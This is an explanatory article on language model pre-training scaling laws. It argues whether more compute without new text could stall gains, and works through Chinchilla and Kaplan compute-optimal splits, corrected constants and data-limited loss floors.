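# Why more compute without new data could stall gains from language model pre-training

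## Pre-training, its inputs and the argument for a stall

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building one, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the network until it predicts that text well. Later stages turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions. The prediction error falls in a regular way as the model, the text and the computation grow together, and developers have improved their models largely by enlarging all three. Computation can keep growing for as long as somebody pays for chips and power, but the supply of text grows more slowly because it depends on how much people write. It is therefore unclear how much more computation will improve models once new text runs short.

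### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model is given the context "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The error at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. It is 0.82 if that token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that".

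Whatever the model predicted, the true word "all" then joins the context, and the model predicts the next token. It now gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for an error of 0.26. The average error over these two positions is 0.54. Researchers report the average over a whole test text as the loss, in nats per token, and a lower loss is better. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each adjustable number in the network affects the loss, and the training program shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it. Pre-training can use so much text because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

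*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. No model can reach a loss of zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty, and a sentence can often continue in several sensible ways. The irreducible loss, E, is the part of the loss that no model and no amount of data can remove.

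Training loss is measured on the text a model learns from, and held-out loss on text kept apart for testing (Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens). The distinction hardly matters while every training passage is new. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of held-out loss, because its runs never exhausted the corpus. Once text repeats, the model can lower its training loss by memorizing passages, which doesn't help it predict new ones. If held-out loss rises as a result, the model is overfitting. The argument below concerns held-out loss.

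### Parameters, tokens, epochs and compute

N is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. U is the number of unique tokens available, and R is the number of epochs, or full passes over them, so D = U × R. For example, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a model with 300 million parameters for 16 epochs on 200 million unique tokens of web text, so D was 3.2 billion.

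Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues derive a simple estimate of it. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token. Working backwards through the network to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N operations per token, and therefore

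C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with context length, but this amount was small for the models studied. Meta trained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these, N in the formula is the number of parameters active per token, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) also uses in its estimates for recent open models. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which by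 the same formula took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model was therefore trained on more than twice as much text as Llama 3 with roughly a quarter of the compute.

Substituting D = U × R gives C ≈ 6 × N × U × R. A developer can therefore use more compute without new data by enlarging the model (N) or repeating the same text more often (R). The formula doesn't determine whether either change lowers the loss.

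### Power laws

The relation between loss and scale is approximately a power law. By the definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, the loss consists of a floor plus an excess that shrinks as some quantity X (parameters, tokens or compute) grows:

L = E + A / X^α.

A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Every tenfold increase in X multiplies the excess by 10^−α, so it always removes the same fraction of the remaining excess. Suppose the floor is 1.7 nats, the present loss is 2.7, and a tenfold increase removes a fifth of the excess. Three tenfold increases take the loss to 2.50, then 2.34, then 2.21. The reductions shrink from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.13, while each requires ten times as much X as the one before.

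For language models α is small. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute divided well between the two. Their formulas have no floor term, so a tenfold increase in parameters removes about 16 percent of the whole loss, compared with 20 percent for tokens and 11 percent for compute. At an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. They saw no departure from these trends at the largest scales they tried, but noted that the curves must eventually level off because natural language is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a formula with an explicit floor, one term for N and one for D.

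These are regularities observed in data, and nobody has derived them from first principles. Loss follows a power law in one input only as long as the other inputs aren't limiting it, and the rest of the argument depends on this condition. Kaplan and colleagues found that when only N or only D grows, returns diminish faster than the law for that input predicts.

### The argument for a stall

The case that pre-training gains must slow has four premises:

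1. With fixed text, loss cannot fall below a floor, however large the model.
2. Compute grows faster than the supply of text.
3. Repeated text stops replacing fresh text after some number of epochs.
4. No other use of compute replaces new text well enough.

Therefore gains from pre-training slow as compute grows.

In the formula C ≈ 6 × N × U × R, U falls behind C by premise 2, so a developer must put the extra compute into N, where premise 1 sets a limit, or into R, where premise 3 does. Premise 4 covers uses of compute outside the formula. The conclusion needs all four premises, because a single effective use of the extra compute would be enough to keep the loss falling.

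The floor in premise 1 is higher than the irreducible loss E and is specific to a particular body of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) distinguishes the lowest loss a model of a given size can reach with unlimited fresh text from the lowest loss that unlimited compute can reach on a given corpus. Only the second limit matters to the argument. Kim and colleagues define it formally as the minimum loss over every choice of model size, number of epochs and other training settings, with the text held constant. This data-limited floor depends on the training method as well as the text, and a better method may lower it, so premise 1 is not enough to establish the conclusion by itself.

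Premise 2 is about growth rates. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text by 3 percent. If both rates held for five years, compute would grow about a thousandfold and text by 16 percent. This gap matters because, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, the best use of a growing compute budget raises N and D in about equal proportion. A thousandfold increase in compute would therefore require about 32 times as many tokens.

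Researchers can measure how well repeated text replaces fresh text, which is the subject of premise 3. Qin and colleagues use a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 1 means that an extra token made from old text is worth as much as a fresh one and 0 means that it is worth nothing. Multiplying the number of extra tokens by the coefficient and adding the number of original ones gives the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would produce the same loss. Under premise 3, effective data stops growing at some point, however many epochs follow. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a much-cited 2023 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four epochs were nearly as good as fresh text for the models and data tested, with quickly diminishing gains after that.

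Premise 4 is the most open-ended of the four. It covers using a model to paraphrase the corpus, training several models and averaging their predictions, constraining the model more strongly so that it memorizes less, and adding a training stage before pre-training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* treats several of these as competing ways to use compute after the natural text has run out. The premise also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so experiments can refute it but can hardly establish it.

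What counts as "well enough" depends on how far ahead one is looking. A method that made any given text worth, say, five times as much as before would lower the floor once, and the loss would then flatten at the new level. For gains to continue indefinitely on a fixed corpus, a method would have to extract more and more from the text as compute grows, until only the irreducible loss is left. A one-time improvement can still postpone a stall by years, so it may refute the premise for a developer planning the next two models but not for someone asking about the next two decades.

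The argument implies that gains would eventually stall, but not when. The floor could be so far below present losses that nobody will come near it for a long time, or developers could have almost reached it.

### What "stall" can mean

People use the word for at least three different things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The mildest form of stall is the ordinary diminishing return of a power law. Each further nat of improvement takes more compute than the last, even with unlimited fresh text, as in the example above, where three tenfold increases brought smaller and smaller improvements. A plot of loss against money spent therefore flattens, but this is not evidence of a data shortage. On logarithmic axes, with the floor subtracted from the loss, the same curve is a straight line.

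The four premises imply that the loss will flatten at a floor set by the amount of data, and Kim and colleagues produced this stall on a small scale. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed 200 million tokens of text and retuned the settings for each size, including a much stronger than usual penalty on large weights. The held-out losses fit the formula 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. This gives 3.47 nats at 1.4 billion parameters. Ten times as many parameters would bring the loss to about 3.43, and making the model even larger would not lower it noticeably. Ordinary diminishing returns also follow a power law with a floor, but that floor is E, which nothing lowers, whereas more text would lower the floor that Kim and colleagues found.

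More compute can also make the loss rise. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens with the usual weak penalty, its held-out loss went back up after too many epochs. A model of 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one of 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each. A developer who watches the held-out loss can avoid the rise by stopping earlier or choosing the smaller model, so in practice the loss levels off and some compute goes unused.

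A halt in pre-training gains would not by itself halt AI progress, because pre-training is only one of several sources of it. Developers can improve a pre-trained model through the stages that Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning and preference alignment. They can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek credits this longer computation with substantial gains. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting large amounts of compute into the reasoning of models they had already pre-trained, which for a time brought comparable improvements at far lower cost.

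Loss also does not translate into ability at a fixed rate. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss can hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and that near the lowest achievable loss, even a small reduction might mean a large improvement in quality.

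## How model size, training tokens and compute trade off

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. The amount of text developers need as budgets grow depends on how that split changes, and researchers have reached two very different conclusions about this.

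Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most new compute should go into making models larger. In their fits, the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens D grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about five times as large but trains on less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, and developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

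If this advice had been right, text would have been a much weaker constraint, because a thousandfold increase in compute would need about 6.5 times as many tokens, rather than the 32 times needed when model size and tokens grow equally. But Kaplan and colleagues noticed that, at some scale, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows for so few tokens. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail by then.

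### Three estimates of the best split

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revisited how best to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first fixed the model size and varied the length of training. Each size had four runs, the longest planned for 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. The paper identified the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs. Both grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50.

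In their second method, they fixed the compute at each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to loss against model size at each budget to estimate the best size. This method, known as isoFLOP analysis, gave exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D.

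The third method fits one formula for the loss to all the final results and calculates the best split from it. It gave 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

All three estimates implied that Gopher was far too large for the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP of compute DeepMind used to train it, and that the best model for that much compute would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

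The two models differed in more than size and token count. Chinchilla used a newer version of the training algorithm, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same text sources. Its training data was also four times as large and may have included more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the question-answering results than on the losses. They had only these two comparable runs at that scale. They also noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at the highest compute budgets than a power law predicts. If that trend holds, large models need even more text than their estimates imply.

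### The loss law and its optimum

The formula behind the third method has become known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A / N^α is the additional loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B / D^β is the additional loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. If D, the number of training tokens, cannot grow, B / D^β does not shrink however large the model is.

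To find the best split for a budget C, substitute D = C / (6N):

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−α × A / N^(α+1) + β × B × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C / (6N) again gives a simple condition:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Making the model 1 percent larger reduces the model-size term by about α percent. With compute fixed, it also means training on 1 percent fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel.

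Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α+β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α+β)). When α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so N and D each grow as the square root of compute and their ratio never changes. If α is larger than β, the model-size term shrinks faster than the data term, and D has to grow faster than N to keep the two in balance.

The exponents determine how the best split between parameters and tokens changes with compute, and G sets its level. In the table that Hoffmann and colleagues derived from their first method, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion. The rule of thumb that compute-optimal training takes about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

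With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120 × N². For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, N is the square root of 10^24 / 120, or about 91 billion parameters, and D is about 1.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies both by ten, to 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. If a developer had started from the same 91-billion-parameter model but followed the 2020 exponents, the larger budget would have produced a model with 2.6 trillion parameters trained on only 6.3 trillion tokens.

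### Why the 2020 and 2022 results differ

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate schedule, but two studies from 2024 found that the schedule explained little of it. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 experiments used a single schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, so the learning rate had barely fallen when the shorter runs reached their best point. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made training on fewer tokens look worse than it was.

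Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference between the two results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The table is a negligible share of a large model, but the 2020 study included very small models. By the formula that Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models, a network with 1 million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million outside it has about 20 million. Going from the first to the second is a tenfold increase by the 2020 count, but the whole model grows only 3.5 times. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

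They checked this by generating artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law, over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and analysing them without counting the embedding parameters. The exponent for N was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

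Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked from the other end. They reproduced the 2020 setup on two collections of web text and then changed one feature at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The exponent for N moved as follows:

| Setup, each change added to the last | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
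| 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its weights.

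The output layer, which turns the network's final state into token probabilities, causes much the same counting problem as the embeddings. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. In the 2020 setup, the warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens. Small models had to train past it to do well, so they seemed to need a lot of text even at low compute budgets. This made the need for text seem to grow slowly as budgets rose. The batches, of about half a million tokens, were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred weight updates per run.

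Both studies find that what gets counted contributes to the discrepancy and that learning-rate decay matters little. They differ on which other causes are needed. Counting and small scale are enough to explain the corrected 0.73, but explaining the raw 0.88 also requires the warm-up and the optimizer settings. Porian and colleagues trained no model larger than 901 million parameters, so they cannot confirm the 2022 exponents at large scale. But the flaws they found in the 2020 setup all fade as models grow, so there is little reason to expect the 2020 exponent to hold for large models.

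### Errors in the published constants

The third method had a problem of its own. It disagreed slightly with the other two on the exponents and by a wide margin on the number of tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate it. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading model size and compute from the position of each point and the loss from its colour. Refitting the same formula gave different constants:

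| | Original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent of N in compute | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Exponent of D in compute | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at about Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

Two mistakes explain the difference. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains the paper's very narrow error ranges, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

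The refit makes the third method agree with the other two and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. Its estimate of B is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293, more than half the estimate itself, although α and β are each known to within about 0.02.

With the refitted constants, the law implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its 280 billion parameters leave a model-size term of only 0.050 nats, but its 300 billion tokens leave a data term of 0.132. Chinchilla's terms are nearly equal, at 0.082 and 0.075. The predicted losses differ by only 0.026 nats (2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla), but such small differences can take a lot of compute to close. A compute-optimal run could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute, and Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU.

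The constants also determine how quickly gains diminish when fresh text is plentiful. Along the compute-optimal path, the loss in excess of E shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Pearce and Song calculate this exponent as 0.155 for the original constants and 0.178 for the refitted ones. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes 30 percent of the remaining excess under the original fit and 34 percent under the refit.

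### How far to trust the law

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that for all 50 models in the 2022 paper's appendix, the stated number of parameters differs from what the standard formula gives for the stated architecture, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. They repeated the refit with three different ways of counting parameters. Each time, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and fell by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

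They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters but keeps it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model makes the ratio drift with compute, because the addition matters more for small models. The embedding parameters had a similar effect in the 2020 study. All of these tests reuse the 2022 training runs, so they show that the result holds despite counting errors, but not whether it holds for other models and other text.

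*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the exponents that other groups have measured. Excluding the 2020 result, the values for standard language models on web text range from 0.45 to 0.58 for N and from 0.42 to 0.55 for D. With these values for D, a thousandfold increase in compute would need between 18 and 45 times as many tokens. Even the lower end of this wide range is nearly three times the 2020 figure.

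Part of the spread may come from the isoFLOP method, which many leading developers use. It fits parabolas to valleys that are not exactly parabolic, and researchers do not always centre their model sizes on the lowest point. Czech and colleagues reanalysed the runs that Meta published for Llama 3 and found that the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the Chinchilla law did. They estimate that following the parabolas would waste 6.5 percent of the training compute. The waste is small relative to the error in token count because the bottom of the valley is nearly flat. A developer can miss the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of two and waste little compute, but Gopher, with about one token per parameter, missed it by a factor of nearly 20.

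The form of the law is also open to question. Its terms are added together, so a given increase in text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula for N and D, the benefit of increasing either one depends on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines this dependence with exponents like those of the Chinchilla law. On one large collection of runs, the resulting formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds and the error in predicting longer training by more than half. The improvement almost disappeared for the most distant predictions.

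When a developer has run out of new text, enlarging the model lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters, moving it further from the ratios that researchers usually study. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests scaling laws fitted to runs that all share one ratio. At other ratios, the Chinchilla law accounted for 78 percent of the variation in loss, and the 2020 formula for 50 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio widely, but Besiroglu and colleagues had to drop five of the recovered runs from their main fit because the formula described them badly. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

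E is also hard to estimate. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits D into batch size and number of steps and gives each its own term. At the best batch size, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Fitting it to two collections of training runs gave quite different values for E, A and α. For one collection, E was near zero, which would mean that language is perfectly predictable. Schaipp suspects that the values differ because the models were trained differently. The fit still predicted the best batch size well, so a formula can be useful for making training choices even if it estimates the lowest possible loss poorly.

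### What moves the ratio away from 20

Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Other factors change the compute-optimal ratio itself.

The best number of training tokens per parameter depends on how much text the tokenizer puts in each token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models whose tokens averaged from 1 to 12 bytes of text (a byte is roughly one English letter). The best ratio of text to model size was nearly constant when they measured text in bytes, at about 60 bytes per parameter. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token in English, and about 59 for a model that reads single characters.

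A coarser tokenizer reduces the compute needed to process each byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the freed compute is best used to enlarge the model and the training text about equally, so coarser tokenization does not reduce the need for text.

The evidence on data quality is less clear. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a quality term to the Chinchilla law, on the grounds that a billion good tokens can improve a model far more than a billion noisy or redundant ones, but this does not settle whether better text also changes the best ratio of model size to tokens. DeepSeek concluded in 2024 that it does. According to figures collected by Czech and colleagues, DeepSeek's exponent for N was 0.45 on an early version of its own data, 0.52 on a later version and 0.58 on OpenWebText2, which DeepSeek considered the best of the three. Cleaner text would then favour larger models and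 fewer tokens. But Porian and colleagues obtained 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek's exponent was higher because OpenWebText2 is small and its runs repeated some of the text.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of filtered web text. This supports DeepSeek less than it appears to, because the ratio hardly changed between different methods of selecting the text, and it should have changed if quality were driving it. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token could produce a similarly low ratio.

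The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also depend on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which recalling facts benefited from more parameters and reasoning from more text. In its own experiments, accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Enlarging a model on a fixed body of text may therefore make it worse at reasoning, even while the loss is still improving.

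Mixture-of-experts models shift the balance towards text. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a version of the Chinchilla law to more than 280 runs with different numbers of experts, the interchangeable parts among which the model chooses. Their fit gives these compute-optimal configurations:

| Compute (FLOP) | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
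|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 5.7 |
| 10^20 | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10^22 | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 4.7 |
| 10^22 | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

The ratio for dense models is about 5 here, a quarter of the usual figure, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the numbers. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that the ratio rises with the number of experts at every budget, but it uses the same published configurations, so it is not an independent check. It cites a separate study by the team behind the Ling models, which also found that more data and smaller active models work best. In that study, a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters using less than a seventh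 of the compute.

This efficiency has a drawback for a developer short of text. In the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the 32-expert model makes the best use of 10^22 FLOP, but it needs 55 percent more tokens than the best dense model trained with the same compute.

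## What a fixed dataset does to the returns on compute

According to premise 1, the loss on fixed text cannot fall below a floor, however large the model. In the Chinchilla law, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, this follows in one step. If D stays constant while N grows without limit, the model-size term goes to zero, the data term keeps its value, and the loss approaches

L = E + B / D^β.

This floor exceeds the irreducible loss E by B / D^β, which shrinks as the corpus grows. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, E is 1.817 nats. The floor is 1.949 nats for 300 billion tokens, about the number used to train GPT-3, and 1.849 nats for 15 trillion, about the number used to train Llama 3. Under this law, a model with 38 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion.

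Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to runs that never exhausted their text, so it covers only fresh tokens. D counts every token processed, but in this section's calculations it equals U, the number of unique tokens. If repeats counted in full, a developer could reach E on any corpus by training on it enough times. The floor calculated here is for a single pass, and repeated passes can take the loss lower.

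The limit also comes only from the formula's shape. Nobody has trained an infinitely large model, and a formula without a separate data term would have no such limit. The closest thing to a direct observation is the curve Kim and colleagues measured on 200 million tokens, which levelled off at 3.43 nats.

### A worked example

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer then gets 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much compute but no more text, the model grows to 4, 40 or 400 trillion parameters. If text is plentiful, the developer can multiply both parameters and tokens by the square root of the increase in compute. Ten times the compute is then enough for 1.3 trillion parameters and 47 trillion tokens, and 1,000 times is enough for 13 trillion and 474 trillion.

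The table gives the predicted loss in excess of E, in nats, with the refitted constants and with the original ones from 2022.

| Compute | Refit: larger model only | Refit: model and text together | Original: larger model only | Original: model and text together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 10 times | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| 100 times | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.059 |
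| 1,000 times | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| Unlimited | 0.032 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |

With the refitted constants, the lack of new text raises the loss by only 0.001 nats after the first tenfold increase in compute. The starting run has 37.5 tokens per parameter, more than the optimum under the refit, so it benefits most from a larger model. The difference grows to 0.007 nats at 100 times the compute and 0.013 at 1,000 times.

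With the original constants, the gap is already 0.010 nats after the first tenfold increase. The data term makes up 61 percent of the starting run's excess loss, compared with 42 percent under the refit, so a developer who can only enlarge the model can reduce only the smaller part of that loss.

Enlarging the model without limit lowers the loss by nearly the same amount under both sets of constants, 0.044 nats with the refit and 0.047 with the original fit. The estimated benefit lost by not having more text differs much more. Under the refit, using 1,000 times the compute to enlarge only the model gives the same loss as using about 72 times the compute to enlarge both the model and the dataset. Under the original fit, the equivalent is only about 18 times.

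In both versions, the loss keeps falling as compute grows. Under the refit, three successive tenfold increases in compute on fixed text lower the loss by 0.024, 0.011 and 0.005 nats, so each brings a little under half the gain of the one before. When the text grows too, each brings about two thirds of the previous gain. After a single tenfold increase, a developer watching only the loss would find it hard to tell the two curves apart.

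Calculations based on the original constants make text look like the tighter limit. Besiroglu and colleagues list several works that relied on those constants, including an analysis of the trade-off between carbon footprint and loss. They also mention nostalgebraist's popular blog post "chinchilla's wild implications".

The example extrapolates both versions of the law far beyond the original runs. Among the runs that researchers could recover, the largest model had 16 billion parameters and the longest run used 318 billion tokens. The example starts with 25 times as many parameters and 47 times as many tokens. If compute then grows 100-fold while the text stays fixed, the ratio falls to 0.4 tokens per parameter, which is about where the law stopped describing the original runs well.

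At such ratios, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one after a single pass through the data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of web text. After one pass, a 72-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.87 nats and a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 5.30, although the Chinchilla law predicts a lower loss for the larger model. With several passes and carefully tuned settings, the larger model did better, at 3.34 against 3.62. A developer would therefore need more than one pass to benefit from a very large model, and the last rows of the table are best read as showing how the formula behaves, rather than what single-pass training would achieve.

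### Why a larger model cannot replace missing text

Several theories use the statistics of language to explain why part of the loss depends on text alone, even though a larger model can store more and represent more complicated patterns.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats a model's ability as a collection of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. The model needs some quanta constantly and others hardly ever. If their frequencies follow a power law, the k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to 1 / k^(1+α).

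Suppose a piece must appear some minimum number of times in the training data for a model to learn it. In a corpus of D tokens, the count of the k-th most common piece is roughly proportional to D / k^(1+α), so the number of pieces that reach the minimum, n, grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The rarer pieces remain unlearned. Adding up their frequencies gives an excess loss that shrinks as n^−α, and therefore as D^(−α/(1+α)).

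A fact that comes up once in a trillion tokens appears 15 times in a corpus of 15 trillion. If learning it takes 100 appearances, the developer needs 100 trillion tokens. More parameters give the model room for the fact but do not make the fact appear more often in the corpus.

This theory predicts the data exponent from the model-size exponent, α, so we can roughly check it against the Chinchilla constants. The original α of 0.339 gives a data exponent of 0.253, not far from the original estimate of 0.285. The refitted α of 0.348 gives 0.258, but the refitted data exponent is 0.366. The theory therefore fits the corrected constants worse than the faulty ones. Its general explanation may still be right, since the prediction depends on simplifying assumptions, such as every piece needing the same number of examples.

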